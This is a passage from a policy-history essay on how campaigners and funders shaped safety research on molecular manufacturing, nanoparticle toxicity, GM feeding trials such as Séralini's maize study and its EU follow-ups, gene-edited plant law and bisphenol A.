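The working group took "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" for a retraction. Drexler published the paper in June 2004 with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that nobody needed free-floating assemblers, because a factory the size of a desktop printer could hold rows of simple robot arms, fixed in place and fed with purified materials. The Institute of Physics explained in *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) that an arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

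Production could still grow exponentially, because one factory could make the parts for another. Drexler later estimated that a metre-wide factory would need about 1,000 seconds to do this, the same time he had once given for an assembler to copy itself. But the new design no longer included a machine that could escape and feed on materials in the environment, so runaway replication would now require someone to build such a machine deliberately.

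The paper also argued that grey goo had distracted people from a worse danger, which was that cheap, fast factories could produce ordinary, non-replicating weapons in unprecedented numbers and set off an arms race or a war. Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that talk of goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition between countries. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix add economic upheaval and worldwide oppressive government to the list.

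Journalists reported only the reassuring half of the argument. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Civilisation safe as nanobot threat fades", a reading that the Institute's own title had invited. The ETC Group noted in one paragraph that the press had missed the argument about weapons, then moved on to green goo. The people who knew most about the catastrophic case had tried to replace the runaway-replicator scenario with a more plausible one, but the public heard only that runaway replicators were no longer a threat.

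### Infeasibility, industry and campaigners

Public funders had ignored molecular manufacturing long before the ETC Group mentioned it, so research on runaway replicators had no money for nanoparticle research to take. The best explanation is that scientists did not believe molecular manufacturing would work, and the slow progress since then suggests that they were right, at least about the difficulty.

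Disbelief in Drexler's ideas explains the study's deletion less well. A feasibility study is the usual way to test whether an idea is worth pursuing, and an industry certain that Drexler was wrong had little to fear from one. Adam Keiper made this point in The New Atlantis and challenged Modzelewski and Smalley to welcome the study. Reynolds thought companies feared that if the public heard officials discussing self-replicating machines, it might turn against products such as stain-resistant trousers. Nanotechnology's promoters often said they had learned from the revolt against GM food, so his explanation is believable, but it is an outsider's inference. The Alliance gave McCain's staff a commercial reason, and both motives could have been at work.

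The ETC Group's part in the deletion was too small to support the idea that campaigners crowded out a rival concern. There is no sign that it asked Congress to drop the study, and it called grey goo a red herring only in mid-2004, more than six months after the law passed. It may have contributed indirectly by helping to make the scenario notorious and so giving the industry more reason to avoid it. But Joy and Crichton had already done much of that, and the industry would have had a reason without *The Big Down*. The group's influence is easier to see in the attention given to the toxicity of nanomaterials. Kevin Ausman, who helped to run a federally funded nanotechnology centre at Rice University and thought green goo was science fiction, credited it as the first non-scientific group to take up that issue.

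Attention to molecular manufacturing disappeared, along with one official study. By 2015 the American government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology, but GiveWell found no focused effort on molecular manufacturing within it. Social scientists who worked on the ethics of nanotechnology mostly wrote about nanomaterials. The Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 in 2013, perhaps only part of it for this subject, and another organisation in the field had $2,194. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making the technology safer, like those that already existed for artificial intelligence.

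The neglect may have done little harm so far. GiveWell's reviewer, Nick Beckstead, a former colleague of Drexler's at Oxford, interviewed five specialists, including Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and Moriarty. They generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle and that, barring a secret crash programme, anyone watching the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming. The sample is small, and the argument depends on somebody watching. GiveWell suggested subjects that a philanthropist might still fund research on, including arms control, which Drexler and Phoenix had tried to raise eleven years earlier.

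## Nanoparticle toxicity research, 2004 to 2026

After Britain's scientific academies dismissed grey goo in July 2004, the main safety question about nanotechnology was whether particles already in sunscreens and car parts could make people ill. Familiar materials can behave quite differently as very small particles. Denison (2005) pointed out in *A proposal to increase federal funding of nanotechnology risk research* that aluminium is stable enough for drinks cans but highly explosive in nanoscale form. The few experiments available by then suggested that some nanoparticles could pass from the blood into the brain, and could damage brain, lung and skin tissue. Denison, who worked for Environmental Defense, the group behind *Toxic Ignorance*, wanted the American government to spend at least $100 million a year on research into these risks, up from about $8.5 million in 2004.

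### The safety budget

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates the American government's nanotechnology research but has no research money of its own. Agencies pay for projects from their own budgets and report them under shared headings, which have included environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The EHS figures below come from Denison for 2004, the Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010) for 2005, GAO's *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008) for 2006, and the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) for 2013 and 2015. All totals through 2015 also come from *Nanotechnology*. The remaining figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

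| Fiscal year | Safety heading ($ million) | All nanotechnology research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8.5 | 989 | 0.9% |
| 2005 | 35 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2006 | 37.7 | 1,351 | 2.8% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550 | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,488 | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449 | 1.1% |

The rows are not all comparable, because the initiative has changed its headings several times. Until 2004 agencies sorted their projects under nine "grand challenges". They began to report EHS research separately in 2005, so some of the jump between those two years may come from different counting. By 2024 the heading was "responsible development", which also covers research on ethical, legal and social questions. The last three figures are therefore probably too high for EHS research alone, although agencies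 also report some safety work under other headings. The EPA's total nanotechnology budget does not depend on these headings, and it fell from $18 million in 2010 to $15 million in 2015 and $4.3 million in 2024.

Safety research's share also rose because spending on the whole initiative fell, from $1,913 million in 2010 to $1,550 million in 2013. The $115.1 million spent on safety research in 2013 was 7.4 per cent of the total, but would have been 6.0 per cent if the total had stayed at its 2010 level.

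The White House's 2026 budget request, which Congress can change, would cut funding for the whole initiative by about a third from its 2025 level and funding for responsible development by about two-thirds. Nanotechnology funding at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies dangers at work, would fall from $8 million to zero.

GAO's auditors checked the 2006 figure by reviewing 119 projects that five agencies had reported as mainly about risk. They found that 22 of them, or 18 per cent, were mainly about something else. Those 22 accounted for about the same share of the money. Many explored how to use nanotechnology to clean up pollution, for example by filtering water, or to detect unrelated hazards. The National Science Foundation had funded 20 of the 22.

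The mistake arose because the initiative had dropped one of its old grand challenges, which covered environmental improvement, and agencies had no obvious category for projects already under way. Removing the 22 projects leaves $30.5 million, or about 2.3 per cent of the initiative's spending that year. That total omits research on how to measure nanomaterials, which safety testing requires, because agencies reported it elsewhere. GAO could not quantify this work.

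The 97 projects left after the audit were unevenly spread across topics. Forty-three concerned human health, and 19 of those addressed the same broad question of how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues. Only five dealt with exposure, and none measured how much the general public takes in from factories or consumer products. Regulators need exposure data as well as toxicity data to estimate a risk, as the monarch butterfly studies had shown, so even a well-funded toxicology programme would not have been enough.

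### Who asked for the money

Denison admitted that there was no "magic number" and based his case on the cost of testing. The minimum set of tests that American companies had agreed to run on high-volume chemicals cost about $250,000 per chemical, and he thought it too limited for nanomaterials. The fullest set proposed for Europe's chemicals law would cost up to about $2.2 million, and the tests for a pesticide used on major food crops up to $10 million. At $10 million each, $100 million a year would pay for tests on ten materials. He also cited an estimate that asbestos claims might eventually cost companies $200 billion.

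Andrew Maynard was chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. He made a more modest demand of at least $100 million over two years, according to EHS Today's *Official* (2006). Celia Merzbacher, who co-chaired the committee that ran the initiative, replied that spending was already growing. She also said critics were wrong to calculate the safety share from the initiative's whole budget, because much of it went to electronics and other work that posed little danger to health. She put research on nanomaterials at perhaps $250 million a year, which would make the safety share about 15 per cent. Her objection to the critics' calculation is fair, but it doesn't answer Denison, who based his figure on the cost of testing.

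Officials and industry were also asking for more research. At a government workshop in September 2004, invited experts called for at least a tenfold increase. The president's science adviser, John Marburger, called the toxicity studies under way "a drop in the bucket". The chemical industry drew up a research plan that gave safety questions a high or top priority and called for twenty years of sustained work. Maynard had come from government, where he led nanotechnology safety research at NIOSH. Scientists there estimated that workplace questions alone would need $10 to $20 million a year for at least a decade.

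It is hard to credit the increase to campaigners because so many people were asking for the same thing. Environmental Defense wrote to the head of the initiative in November 2004, when the 2005 fiscal year had already begun, so its request can explain little of the first jump. Earlier campaigning by the ETC Group may have contributed. The budget request for 2011 was $117 million, reaching the level Denison had proposed six years earlier. Campaigners probably helped keep the subject in front of Congress, but safety research would have grown without them.

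At least one agency funded the new research by giving up other work. In 2006 NIOSH was spending $3 million a year on nanotechnology, and its director, John Howard, said the money came out of the institute's existing budget. "We've chosen not to do something and to do nano," he told EHS Today. He did not say what the institute had given up. The sum was small, but this was displacement, since an institute with a shrinking budget took money from work on one or more workplace hazards to study another.

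### Nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes are hollow cylinders of carbon atoms, long and thin like asbestos fibres, which may cause cancer decades after people breathe them in. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012), a study of European policy, records that a Greenpeace report and the German parliament's technology assessment office both drew attention to the resemblance in 2003, so the idea did not come only from campaigners.

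The British academies took it up the following year. Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist on their working group, described its reasoning in *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), Responsible Nano Forum's collection of 28 people's reflections on the academies' report. The physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles, but nobody understood enough about how small particles affect cells to do the same for toxicity. So the group looked for materials that people had already breathed in, and chose asbestos as a guide to nanotubes and polluted air as a guide to rounder particles.

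By 2009 a team at the University of Edinburgh had shown that some carbon nanotubes have asbestos-like properties. A nanotube's toxicity depends partly on its length and shape, and Jaspers noted that the discovery raised further questions, such as whether single-walled or metal tubes have the same properties. Nanomaterials can also clump together or change over their lifetime, so a test on a fresh sample may be a poor guide to the particles that reach workers or rivers. Regulators therefore can't extend one result to everything sold under the same name.

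Seaton thought the finding was enough to act on. He wanted Britain's workplace safety regulator to inspect every site that made or used nanotubes, and he supported posting notices there, if necessary, reading "Caution – asbestos-like materials in use". Meanwhile, according to David Santillo, a Greenpeace scientist who also contributed to the collection, manufacturers in Brussels were arguing that multi-walled nanotubes were just rolled-up graphite and needed no separate registration. In 2010 the European Parliament's environment committee proposed banning nanotubes from electrical equipment.

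Scientists have been slow to settle whether nanotubes cause cancer. In April 2026, NIH toxicologists still planned to finish analyzing their long-term studies of multi-walled nanotubes, the kind that industry had compared to graphite.

In 2009, neither Seaton nor Maynard knew of anyone harmed by engineered nanomaterials. That was reassuring about quick effects, but because diseases like those caused by asbestos take a long time to develop, it was almost no evidence against slow ones. People could also easily blame the wrong cause. In 2010, Danish authorities recalled a spray called NanoCover as toxic to inhale, but the danger apparently came from an ordinary chemical ingredient rather than the size of its particles.

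### Europe's missing campaign

Jaspers found campaigns against nanotechnology "all but inexistent" in Europe, even though opposition to GM crops had been fiercest there. Environmental and consumer groups were busy with GM crops and the REACH chemicals law and had few people to spare. The Green members of the European Parliament, who had more staff and more power, did much of the work that these groups might otherwise have done.

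The description is a little too strong given Jaspers's own evidence, which includes Greenpeace's report and the protesters who prevented public debates in France. Campaigners also became more vocal from 2008. Friends of the Earth demanded a moratorium on nanomaterials in food, and the European Trade Union Confederation called for legal loopholes to be closed. But the European Commission had begun a four-year project on risk assessment methods in 2005, so these demands came too late to have started the research. They were also mostly demands for regulation, which would have made companies do more testing, whatever public funders chose to pay for.

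The campaigners whom Lamprou and Hess interviewed did not think they had much influence on regulation, though they counted the 2011 definition of a nanomaterial as a partial win. In 2009 the European Chemicals Agency had set up three projects to work out how REACH should apply to nanomaterials. Environmental and union representatives joined the one on how to identify a substance. Most participants largely agreed that size and surface treatment should count, but industry insisted on chemical structure alone, so the final report only listed options. Campaigners stayed out of the other two projects, on how to assess the risks, because the work was so technical, even though decisions about assessment methods determine what companies must find out.

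Lack of staff was a large part of the trouble. One environmental campaigner said that a seat on a committee achieved little if a group only had the resources to attend and listen. The people who gave these accounts measured themselves against their own demands, and they may have understated what they achieved earlier in the process. One of them saw the groups' role as defining problems and setting agendas.

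The revolt against GM food probably did more for European research on nanoparticle safety than any campaign about nanotechnology. The European Commission planned to spend €3.5 billion on nanotechnology between 2007 and 2013 and had a lot to lose from another revolt. Its research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, said in 2006 that officials had to consider public concerns "whether or not they are believed to be justified". Jaspers concedes that it is difficult to prove that institutions have learned from experience, and his evidence is mostly such statements and the order of events. But campaigners gave Lamprou and Hess the same explanation, and American officials told GAO that they too wanted to apply the lessons of GM crops.

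Fear of protest did not guarantee generous funding. American officials calculated in 2010 that their government had spent $254 million on environmental, health and safety research in five years, while the European Union and its member states expected to spend roughly $100 million through 2010. The gap is wide, though the Americans had an obvious interest in the comparison and the two sides may not have counted alike.

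### Britain's unfunded recommendation

Britain's academies had asked for £5 to £6 million a year for ten years to develop methods for testing nanomaterials. Seaton reported that the government provided almost no new money. He minded less than his colleagues did, observing that a committee convened on one issue will always ask for more money for it and doesn't have to weigh it against anything else. A funder of medical research would have to weigh a theoretical risk from nanoparticles against pandemics, the ageing population, vaccines, alcohol and air pollution, and Seaton thought the risk was small by that standard.

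His reasoning applies equally to campaign groups. Denison compared the cost of research with the initiative's budget and with the possible cost of harm, but did not consider what else $100 million might do for public health.

Research began in Britain anyway. Seaton and other scientists who already held grants to study air pollution and asbestos formed a loose consortium without specific funding, and its Edinburgh partner produced the nanotube result. Their knowledge of an old hazard let them test a new one quickly. Maynard was more critical of the funders, who he said had hampered nanotube research by disregarding the academies' advice. The two views are compatible, since existing grants may have been enough to show that a danger was real, but finding out which of many nanomaterials share it is a much larger job.

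### What toxicity crowded out

Richard Jones, the physicist who had examined Drexler's designs, argued in the 2009 collection that the slow start had narrowed the public debate. Because Britain had passed up a small, focused investment in toxicity research, the question stayed open and came to dominate public discussion, in his view "crowding out" the far-reaching consequences that nanotechnology might have in the longer term. He is unlikely to have meant grey goo, given his doubts about molecular manufacturing.

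Santillo blamed the people running the debate. He found little sign that anyone had seriously considered the social and ethical recommendations among the academies' 21. Many of the discussions he had attended assumed that nanotechnology was good, and he thought government and industry wanted only "a highly technical debate" about how to make it happen. He was describing scientization from a campaigner's point of view, although Greenpeace had itself helped to put particle toxicity on the agenda. Surber (2025), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, reaches a related conclusion about Europe, where governance bodies pursued safety as a route to innovation.

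Jones and Santillo were giving their impressions, and neither measured anything. The American budget suggests that any crowding out at first affected attention more than money. In the plans for 2006, EHS research had 3.7 per cent of the initiative's budget. A separate heading for ethical, legal and social questions had about 4 per cent, but it also included education, so research on those questions got less than that. Even so, toxicity research was plainly not depriving it of funds. When the initiative cut its headings from eight to five in 2014, EHS research kept its own line and the social heading disappeared. Agencies may have continued the social research, but nobody could follow it in the accounts any longer.

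### From nanotubes to plastics

Safety researchers have since moved towards particles that are made unintentionally. Plastic waste breaks down into microplastics and still smaller nanoplastics, which scientists have found in food, water and human tissue. *Leveraging nanoparticle environmental health and safety research* (Auffan, Lowry and colleagues, October 2024) describes what people studying plastics could learn from work on engineered nanoparticles. That December the initiative updated its safety research strategy for the first time since 2011. According to the National Law Review, the challenges in the new strategy include "emerging nanoscale contaminants of concern".

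Methods from nanotechnology safety research have proved useful for studying other small particles. NIOSH scientists adapted a technique for examining carbon nanotubes to identify plastic particles from human brains, kidneys and livers. Other researchers have used nanotechnology safety tools to study wildfire smoke and the fumes from 3D printers. Researchers in these areas face some of the difficulties that Denison described in 2005, when methods for detecting nanomaterials in the body and the environment were still at an early stage. Two federal health agencies recently reviewed the evidence on how people take in small plastics from fresh water. They started with more than 6,000 papers, used 105, and concluded that the field needs standard methods of measurement.

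The programme began with engineered nanomaterials but now also funds research on plastics and smoke, and the White House has tied the plastics work to its "Make America Healthy Again" agenda. The 2024 strategy still lists gaps in knowledge about engineered nanomaterials as a challenge, but scientists who want to fill them must compete with those studying plastics and smoke for about half the money that safety research had in 2015. NIOSH, which did the work on human tissue, would lose its whole nanotechnology budget under the 2026 request.

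## GM feeding trials and field trials after 2012

The official reviews in 1999 of Arpad Pusztai's potato experiment did not settle whether regulators needed longer feeding trials of GM food. A second disputed rat experiment revived the question in 2012, and the European Union funded years of research on it. Nearly all of that research concerned food safety. Few GM crops grew in Europe by then, so ecologists there had little to study.

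### Two hundred rats

In September 2012, Gilles-Eric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen in France, and seven colleagues published a feeding trial of NK603, a maize that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. Some of the researchers belonged to CRIIGEN, a group that campaigns against the way regulators assess GM food, so campaigners did some of the research themselves.

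The team studied 100 male and 100 female Sprague-Dawley rats for two years, in single-sex groups of ten. One group of each sex ate ordinary maize. Three ate GM maize at 11, 22 or 33 per cent of their diet, and three ate the same amounts of GM maize from fields sprayed with Roundup. The last three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup at 0.1 parts per billion or more.

*Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) reported that females in the treated groups died two to three times as often as the controls. By the start of the last month, 50 to 80 per cent of the treated females had tumours, against 30 per cent of the controls. Treated males had 2.5 to 5.5 times as many signs of liver damage. The harm did not increase with the dose, which the team thought might be a sign of hormone disruption. The team concluded that regulators should require two-year trials of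 GM foods.

Groups of ten rats are too small to show that GM maize caused early deaths. Two of the ten control females died before the control group's average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the worst group fed GM maize. By a standard calculation (Fisher's exact test), chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 per cent of the time, and with six groups of females eating GM maize, there were six chances for one to appear. Nearly all the treated groups did worse than the controls, but this adds little evidence because they shared a single control group of each sex. If those control rats happened to be unusually healthy, every treated group would look worse by comparison.

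The strain makes this more likely. According to Racovita and Spök (2022), in *Strategic science translation in emerging science*, between 5 and 90 per cent of female Sprague-Dawley rats develop mammary tumours without any treatment, depending on their diet, their surroundings and the supplier. (Both had worked on one of the projects that the European Union set up in response.)

Séralini's team answered that Monsanto's 90-day trial of NK603 had used the same strain and taken measurements from ten rats per group. That is a fair reply about the blood and urine tests, but not about tumours, for which international guidelines specify 50 rats of each sex per group. The team said it had not designed a cancer study and called for larger studies to confirm or refute the trend.

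*Food and Chemical Toxicology* retracted Séralini's paper after 14 months. Its editor found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini's team objected that the editor's reasons were already known when the paper was submitted. Sheldon Krimsky, an American scholar of science policy, noted that journals had not retracted Monsanto-funded studies that used similar rat strains and numbers of rats. Another journal republished the paper in June 2014 with the raw data, which the team had at first withheld. That journal's editor stressed that republication was not an endorsement.

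Séralini later co-authored a study that weakened part of the case. *Transcriptome and metabolome analysis of liver and kidneys of rats* (Mesnage, Arno and colleagues, 2017) examined gene activity in organs from the same animals and found that it did not distinguish the rats fed GM maize from the controls.

### The 90-day rule

*Séralini proves again that the EU's GMO evaluation process is flawed* (2016), a post by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, describes the EU's compulsory feeding studies as having followed Séralini's paper. They did, but the proposal was older. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Obligatory animal tests for GM food and feed totally unnecessary* (2012), officials were already discussing compulsory 90-day trials in June 2012, three months before the paper appeared, and Eurogroup for Animals, an animal welfare organisation, asked them to reconsider.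 Racovita and Spök mistakenly place the rule before the paper.

The Commission adopted the rule in April 2013. A company that wants to sell a new GM plant in the EU must feed rodents the whole food for 90 days, even if the plant is only for import. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) may ask for a two-year trial if earlier results justify it. EFSA had advised that compulsory trials were unnecessary. Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, most of whom work for seed companies, say in *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (2025) that the Commission wanted to help member states agree. Their explanation still fits the order of events. Séralini's paper may have made the rule harder to oppose, but it can't have been the rule's origin.

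Article 12 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) also obliged the European Commission to review the 90-day requirement and publish the result by 30 June 2016, paying particular attention to a research project called GRACE.

### GRACE and G-TwYST

GRACE began in June 2012, so it too predates Séralini's paper. It had 19 partners in 13 countries and lasted three and a half years. Séralini can fairly claim to have caused G-TwYST, which ran from April 2014 to April 2018, because the Commission's call for proposals cited his paper by title and asked for a feeding trial of the same maize.

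| | Séralini's study | GRACE | G-TwYST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize | NK603 | MON810, a Bt maize | NK603 |
| Rat strain | Sprague-Dawley | Wistar Han | Wistar Han |
| Longest trial | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Rats of each sex per group in that trial | 10 | 20 | At least 40 |
| GM maize in the diet | 11, 22 and 33% | 11 and 33% | 11 and 33%, and 50% in one 90-day trial |
| Separate groups given Roundup in water | Yes | No | No |

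GRACE ran four 90-day trials as well as the one-year trial. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, two of the 90-day trials produced a considerable number of statistically significant differences in blood measurements and organ weights. The differences did not recur in the other trials, so the researchers treated them as chance findings.

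The G-TwYST results were similar. The first 90-day trial had 25 significant differences in 320 comparisons, and the second had 46 in 648. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about 16 and 32. Measurements from the same rats are related, so a modest excess is not alarming. The researchers found no pattern that looked like poisoning.

The two-year trial is harder to interpret than its conclusion suggests. Of the eight groups fed NK603, five had lower death rates than the controls, one had the same rate and two had higher rates. Males in one of the groups on 33 per cent GM maize died significantly more often. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on G-TwYST attributes these deaths to overeating, but also records that the males that survived to the end ate about as much as the controls. A better argument against blaming the maize is that females on 33 per cent GM maize died much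 less often than their controls, and that pituitary tumours, which caused the extra male deaths, were no more common overall. Anyone attributing the male deaths to the maize would have to explain why the lower female death rate should not be attributed to it too.

In a joint *Policy Brief* published in 2018 by the Julius Kühn Institute, a German federal research institute, researchers from the two projects said they saw no need to keep feeding trials compulsory. One reason was that the trials could miss a weak poison. A toxicologist can give rats far more of a chemical than any person would be exposed to, but rats fed too much maize become malnourished, so the highest possible dose is low. Trials that measure everything without a specific suspicion will also turn up random differences. The researchers would keep feeding trials for plants whose genetics or composition had already given cause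 for concern.

France paid for a third project, GMO90+, and its results were largely negative too.

### Replies from campaigners

CRIIGEN dismissed all three projects as irrelevant to Séralini's results because their aims and protocols differed. This is partly right, because nobody repeated his experiment with the same strain and Roundup groups, so nobody has shown directly what went wrong in it. But his paper mattered because it suggested that NK603 was dangerous to eat, and G-TwYST tested that with far more animals and a strain less prone to tumours. If the danger were as large as he reported, a two-year trial of this size should have detected it.

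Testbiotech, a German group critical of GM crops, examined the results more closely. In *Feeding study with genetically engineered maize NK603* (2018), it accepted that the diets had caused no health effects and that the G-TwYST study largely followed international standards. But it wanted Sprague-Dawley rats included, arguing that a sensitive strain might reveal subtle effects. It also noted that the maize had been sprayed with Roundup only once, whereas farmers often spray more than once and at higher doses. The pellets therefore contained little residue, and long storage may have reduced it further. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019) confirms the single spraying and reports that moths infested the stored maize in 2015 and mice appeared in the store the following year.

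Testbiotech's objection about spraying is sound, and it limits what G-TwYST can show about residues. Testbiotech was also right that NK603 on its own was already an old product. Much of the maize then sold combined several inserted genes, with up to six insecticidal proteins in one plant. Nobody had tested these combinations for long-term effects, and the 90-day rule exempts them when breeders make them by crossing GM plants. Because the EU concentrated on the maize in Séralini's paper, it learned a great deal about a plant that few people were likely to eat by itself.

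Testbiotech also objected to the choice of scientists. The same people worked on several EU projects, and G-TwYST's coordinator, Pablo Steinberg, had been affiliated with the International Life Sciences Institute, which food and agrochemical companies fund. The Greens repeated an accusation that two-thirds of GRACE's partners had links to the GM industry. Such links are a reason to check the data, which both projects made possible by putting their results in an open database.

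Another complaint was that campaigners could comment on the findings but had no part in planning. Steinberg and colleagues report instead that participants at a meeting in Vienna in December 2014 strongly supported a trial with 50 per cent maize, and that the project added one. But EFSA had already proposed that dose, and nobody outside the project chose the scientists.

### What the money went to

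The Greens also objected to how the EU divided its research money. By their figures, €425 million, or 67 per cent of EU research money for agriculture and food, went to applying biotechnology, and only €20 million to evaluating its risks. As in the American argument over nanotechnology, the ratio of about 21 to 1 depends on what the larger figure includes, and "biotechnology" can cover much more than GM crops. The ratio also can't show whether €20 million was too little, because a maize with no sign of toxicity may not justify more spending on risk research.

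Based on the figures, feeding trials appear to have competed for a small pool of funding. G-TwYST drew on the EU's general research programme, which had a fixed budget, so it presumably took money from other projects, though nobody has identified them. GRACE's plans also favoured rat studies. The project ran five new feeding experiments but relied on reviews of existing studies for the environmental effects of GM crops.

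### A rule nobody reviewed

The projects changed few minds. EFSA and the companies had thought compulsory trials unnecessary before the research began, and CRIIGEN still wanted two-year trials of every GM food. Testbiotech's position shifted slightly. It acknowledged that scientists had now examined NK603 more thoroughly than most GM plants and that rat trials might not be the best method, but it wanted to keep the 90-day rule as a source of basic data until someone found a better method. Its preferred solution was for the EU to approve far fewer GM plants.

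Both sides thus agreed that the test was weak. The researchers concluded that companies should stop doing it, whereas Testbiotech concluded that nobody could yet vouch for the products' safety. The chlorine campaigners had similarly argued that regulators could not clear chemicals by testing them one at a time.

The Commission missed its deadline for reviewing the rule. More than two years later, it had only agreed to put the subject on the agenda of a future meeting, according to *GMOs*, an article by Meunier and Krinke (2018) for the French campaign group Inf'OGM. The rule remained in force in late 2025. Dropping it would have reopened the dispute among governments that it was meant to ease, and companies, not the Commission, pay for the trials.

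Companies still feed rats to meet an EU requirement that the EU's own advisers consider unnecessary. In 2024, EFSA's panel stated in *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 94804* that animal studies of that maize were not needed, then reviewed the 90-day study of 96 rats that the law had required the company to supply. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues describe a maize that the EU approved in 2004 based partly on a 90-day trial. When companies applied from 2015 to sell new crosses containing it, EFSA asked for another trial because the old one didn't follow guidance that EFSA had issued later.

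According to the paper, the cost of EU approval has also left the market to the few developers that can afford it and disadvantaged small firms and public institutions. Some of its authors work for the seed companies Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF, so they are well placed to judge this. Many campaigners had opposed GM crops because they feared that a handful of corporations would control seed.

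### Maize from Ontario

The EU had approved NK603 for food and feed but not for cultivation, so G-TwYST grew its maize at a University of Guelph field station in Ontario. In December 2014 it flew about 16 tonnes of kernels to Germany. GRACE could buy its maize in Spain because MON810 was the only GM crop that farmers grew commercially in the EU.

Where maize is grown matters a great deal in ecological studies, though fairly little in feeding trials. In the monarch studies, the share of young caterpillars feeding while maize shed its pollen differed greatly between Iowa and Ontario, so a measurement in one region could not be applied to another. The results of Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations likewise depended on local weeds and on the herbicides that British farmers already used. Repeating such a comparison, or following it through several seasons and newer combinations of herbicides, requires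 planting the crops.

Regulators no longer have much reason to ask for European field trials either. When Syngenta applied in 2025 to sell a soybean that tolerates four types of herbicide, it sought permission only for import and processing. *Assessment of genetically modified soybean DAS‐44406 × FG72* (Casacuberta, Barro and colleagues, 2026) describes field trials at three American sites, which measured the proteins in the plants. The panel considered what would happen to the European environment if seed spilled in transit. It did not need to ask how the herbicides affect weeds, insects and birds in the fields, because the soybeans are grown on another continent.

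Campaigners helped to bring this about by opposing cultivation, and some protesters damaged experiments, as they had during the British trials. A scientist who expects protesters to pull up a crop has good reason to plant it abroad or study something else. Research lost this way leaves little trace in funding records, like the proposals that Kempner's scientists never wrote. Vandalism was only one cause. Companies had little reason to pay for ecological research in Europe once they were unlikely to sell seed there, and G-TwYST gave legal reasons for going to Canada.

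### Gene-edited plants

Since the 2000s, breeders have been able to alter a plant's own genes at a chosen point, most easily with a tool called CRISPR, without necessarily adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with these techniques were GMOs subject to the full rules, so companies would have had to supply the same risk studies as for older GM crops.

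The European Parliament reversed much of this on 17 June 2026. The new law sorts plants into two categories, according to the Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, they treat it like any conventional plant. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, reports that these plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation under an adapted version of the GM rules. The law will apply from 2028.

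Herbicide-tolerant plants and plants that produce insecticide cannot enter category 1. These traits prompted the British trials and the monarch studies, so the old disputes still determine which new plants must be tested. A drought-tolerant maize or a low-gluten wheat could reach the market after a check of its genetic changes, without required studies of its effects on the animals that eat it or the field around it.

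Supporters can reply that this is already true of conventional varieties, and that it makes little sense to test only one of two identical plants because of how a breeder made it. The critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders. Meunier's *The European Commission as absolute ruler over GMO and pesticide legislation?* had warned in January 2026 that the Commission's proposals would remove almost all regulation of GM plants and microorganisms.

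The law may still make some research easier. If officials treat a category 1 plant as conventional, an ecologist should be able to sow it without the permit that a GM field trial requires. A public funder would have to pay for the study, since the company selling the seed will no longer need the result.

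## Bisphenol A and PFAS, 2005 to 2026

Séralini's paper led the European Union to spend four years studying one variety of maize that few people were likely to eat by itself. Campaigns against chemicals can similarly concentrate research, because one name fits in a headline more easily than thousands of untested compounds. Bisphenol A and PFAS are two of the most prominent names of this century. Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastic and to line food cans. It leaves the body quickly, but most people take in more every day. PFAS are a family of fluorine compounds that make pans non-stick and clothing waterproof, and some of them stay in the blood for years.

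### Bisphenol A becomes a priority

In 1998, the American geneticist Patricia Hunt was studying how hormones affect mouse eggs when abnormal eggs turned up in her untreated animals too. After a month she traced them to BPA leaking from plastic cages worn down by repeated washing, according to Environmental Health News' *On the edge of research honesty*.

Many other scientists were already studying bisphenol A (BPA). Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues count more than 800 studies of its health effects between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s (*Consortium-Based Science*, 2012). By 2008 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of NIH, had funded 39 grants on BPA, all of which scientists had proposed on their own initiative.

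Consumer and environmental groups campaigned to get BPA out of baby bottles and food packaging. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had earlier sued the EPA over hormone screening, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop allowing BPA in materials that touch food. The FDA refused in March 2012, citing insufficient evidence of harm at the levels people normally take in.

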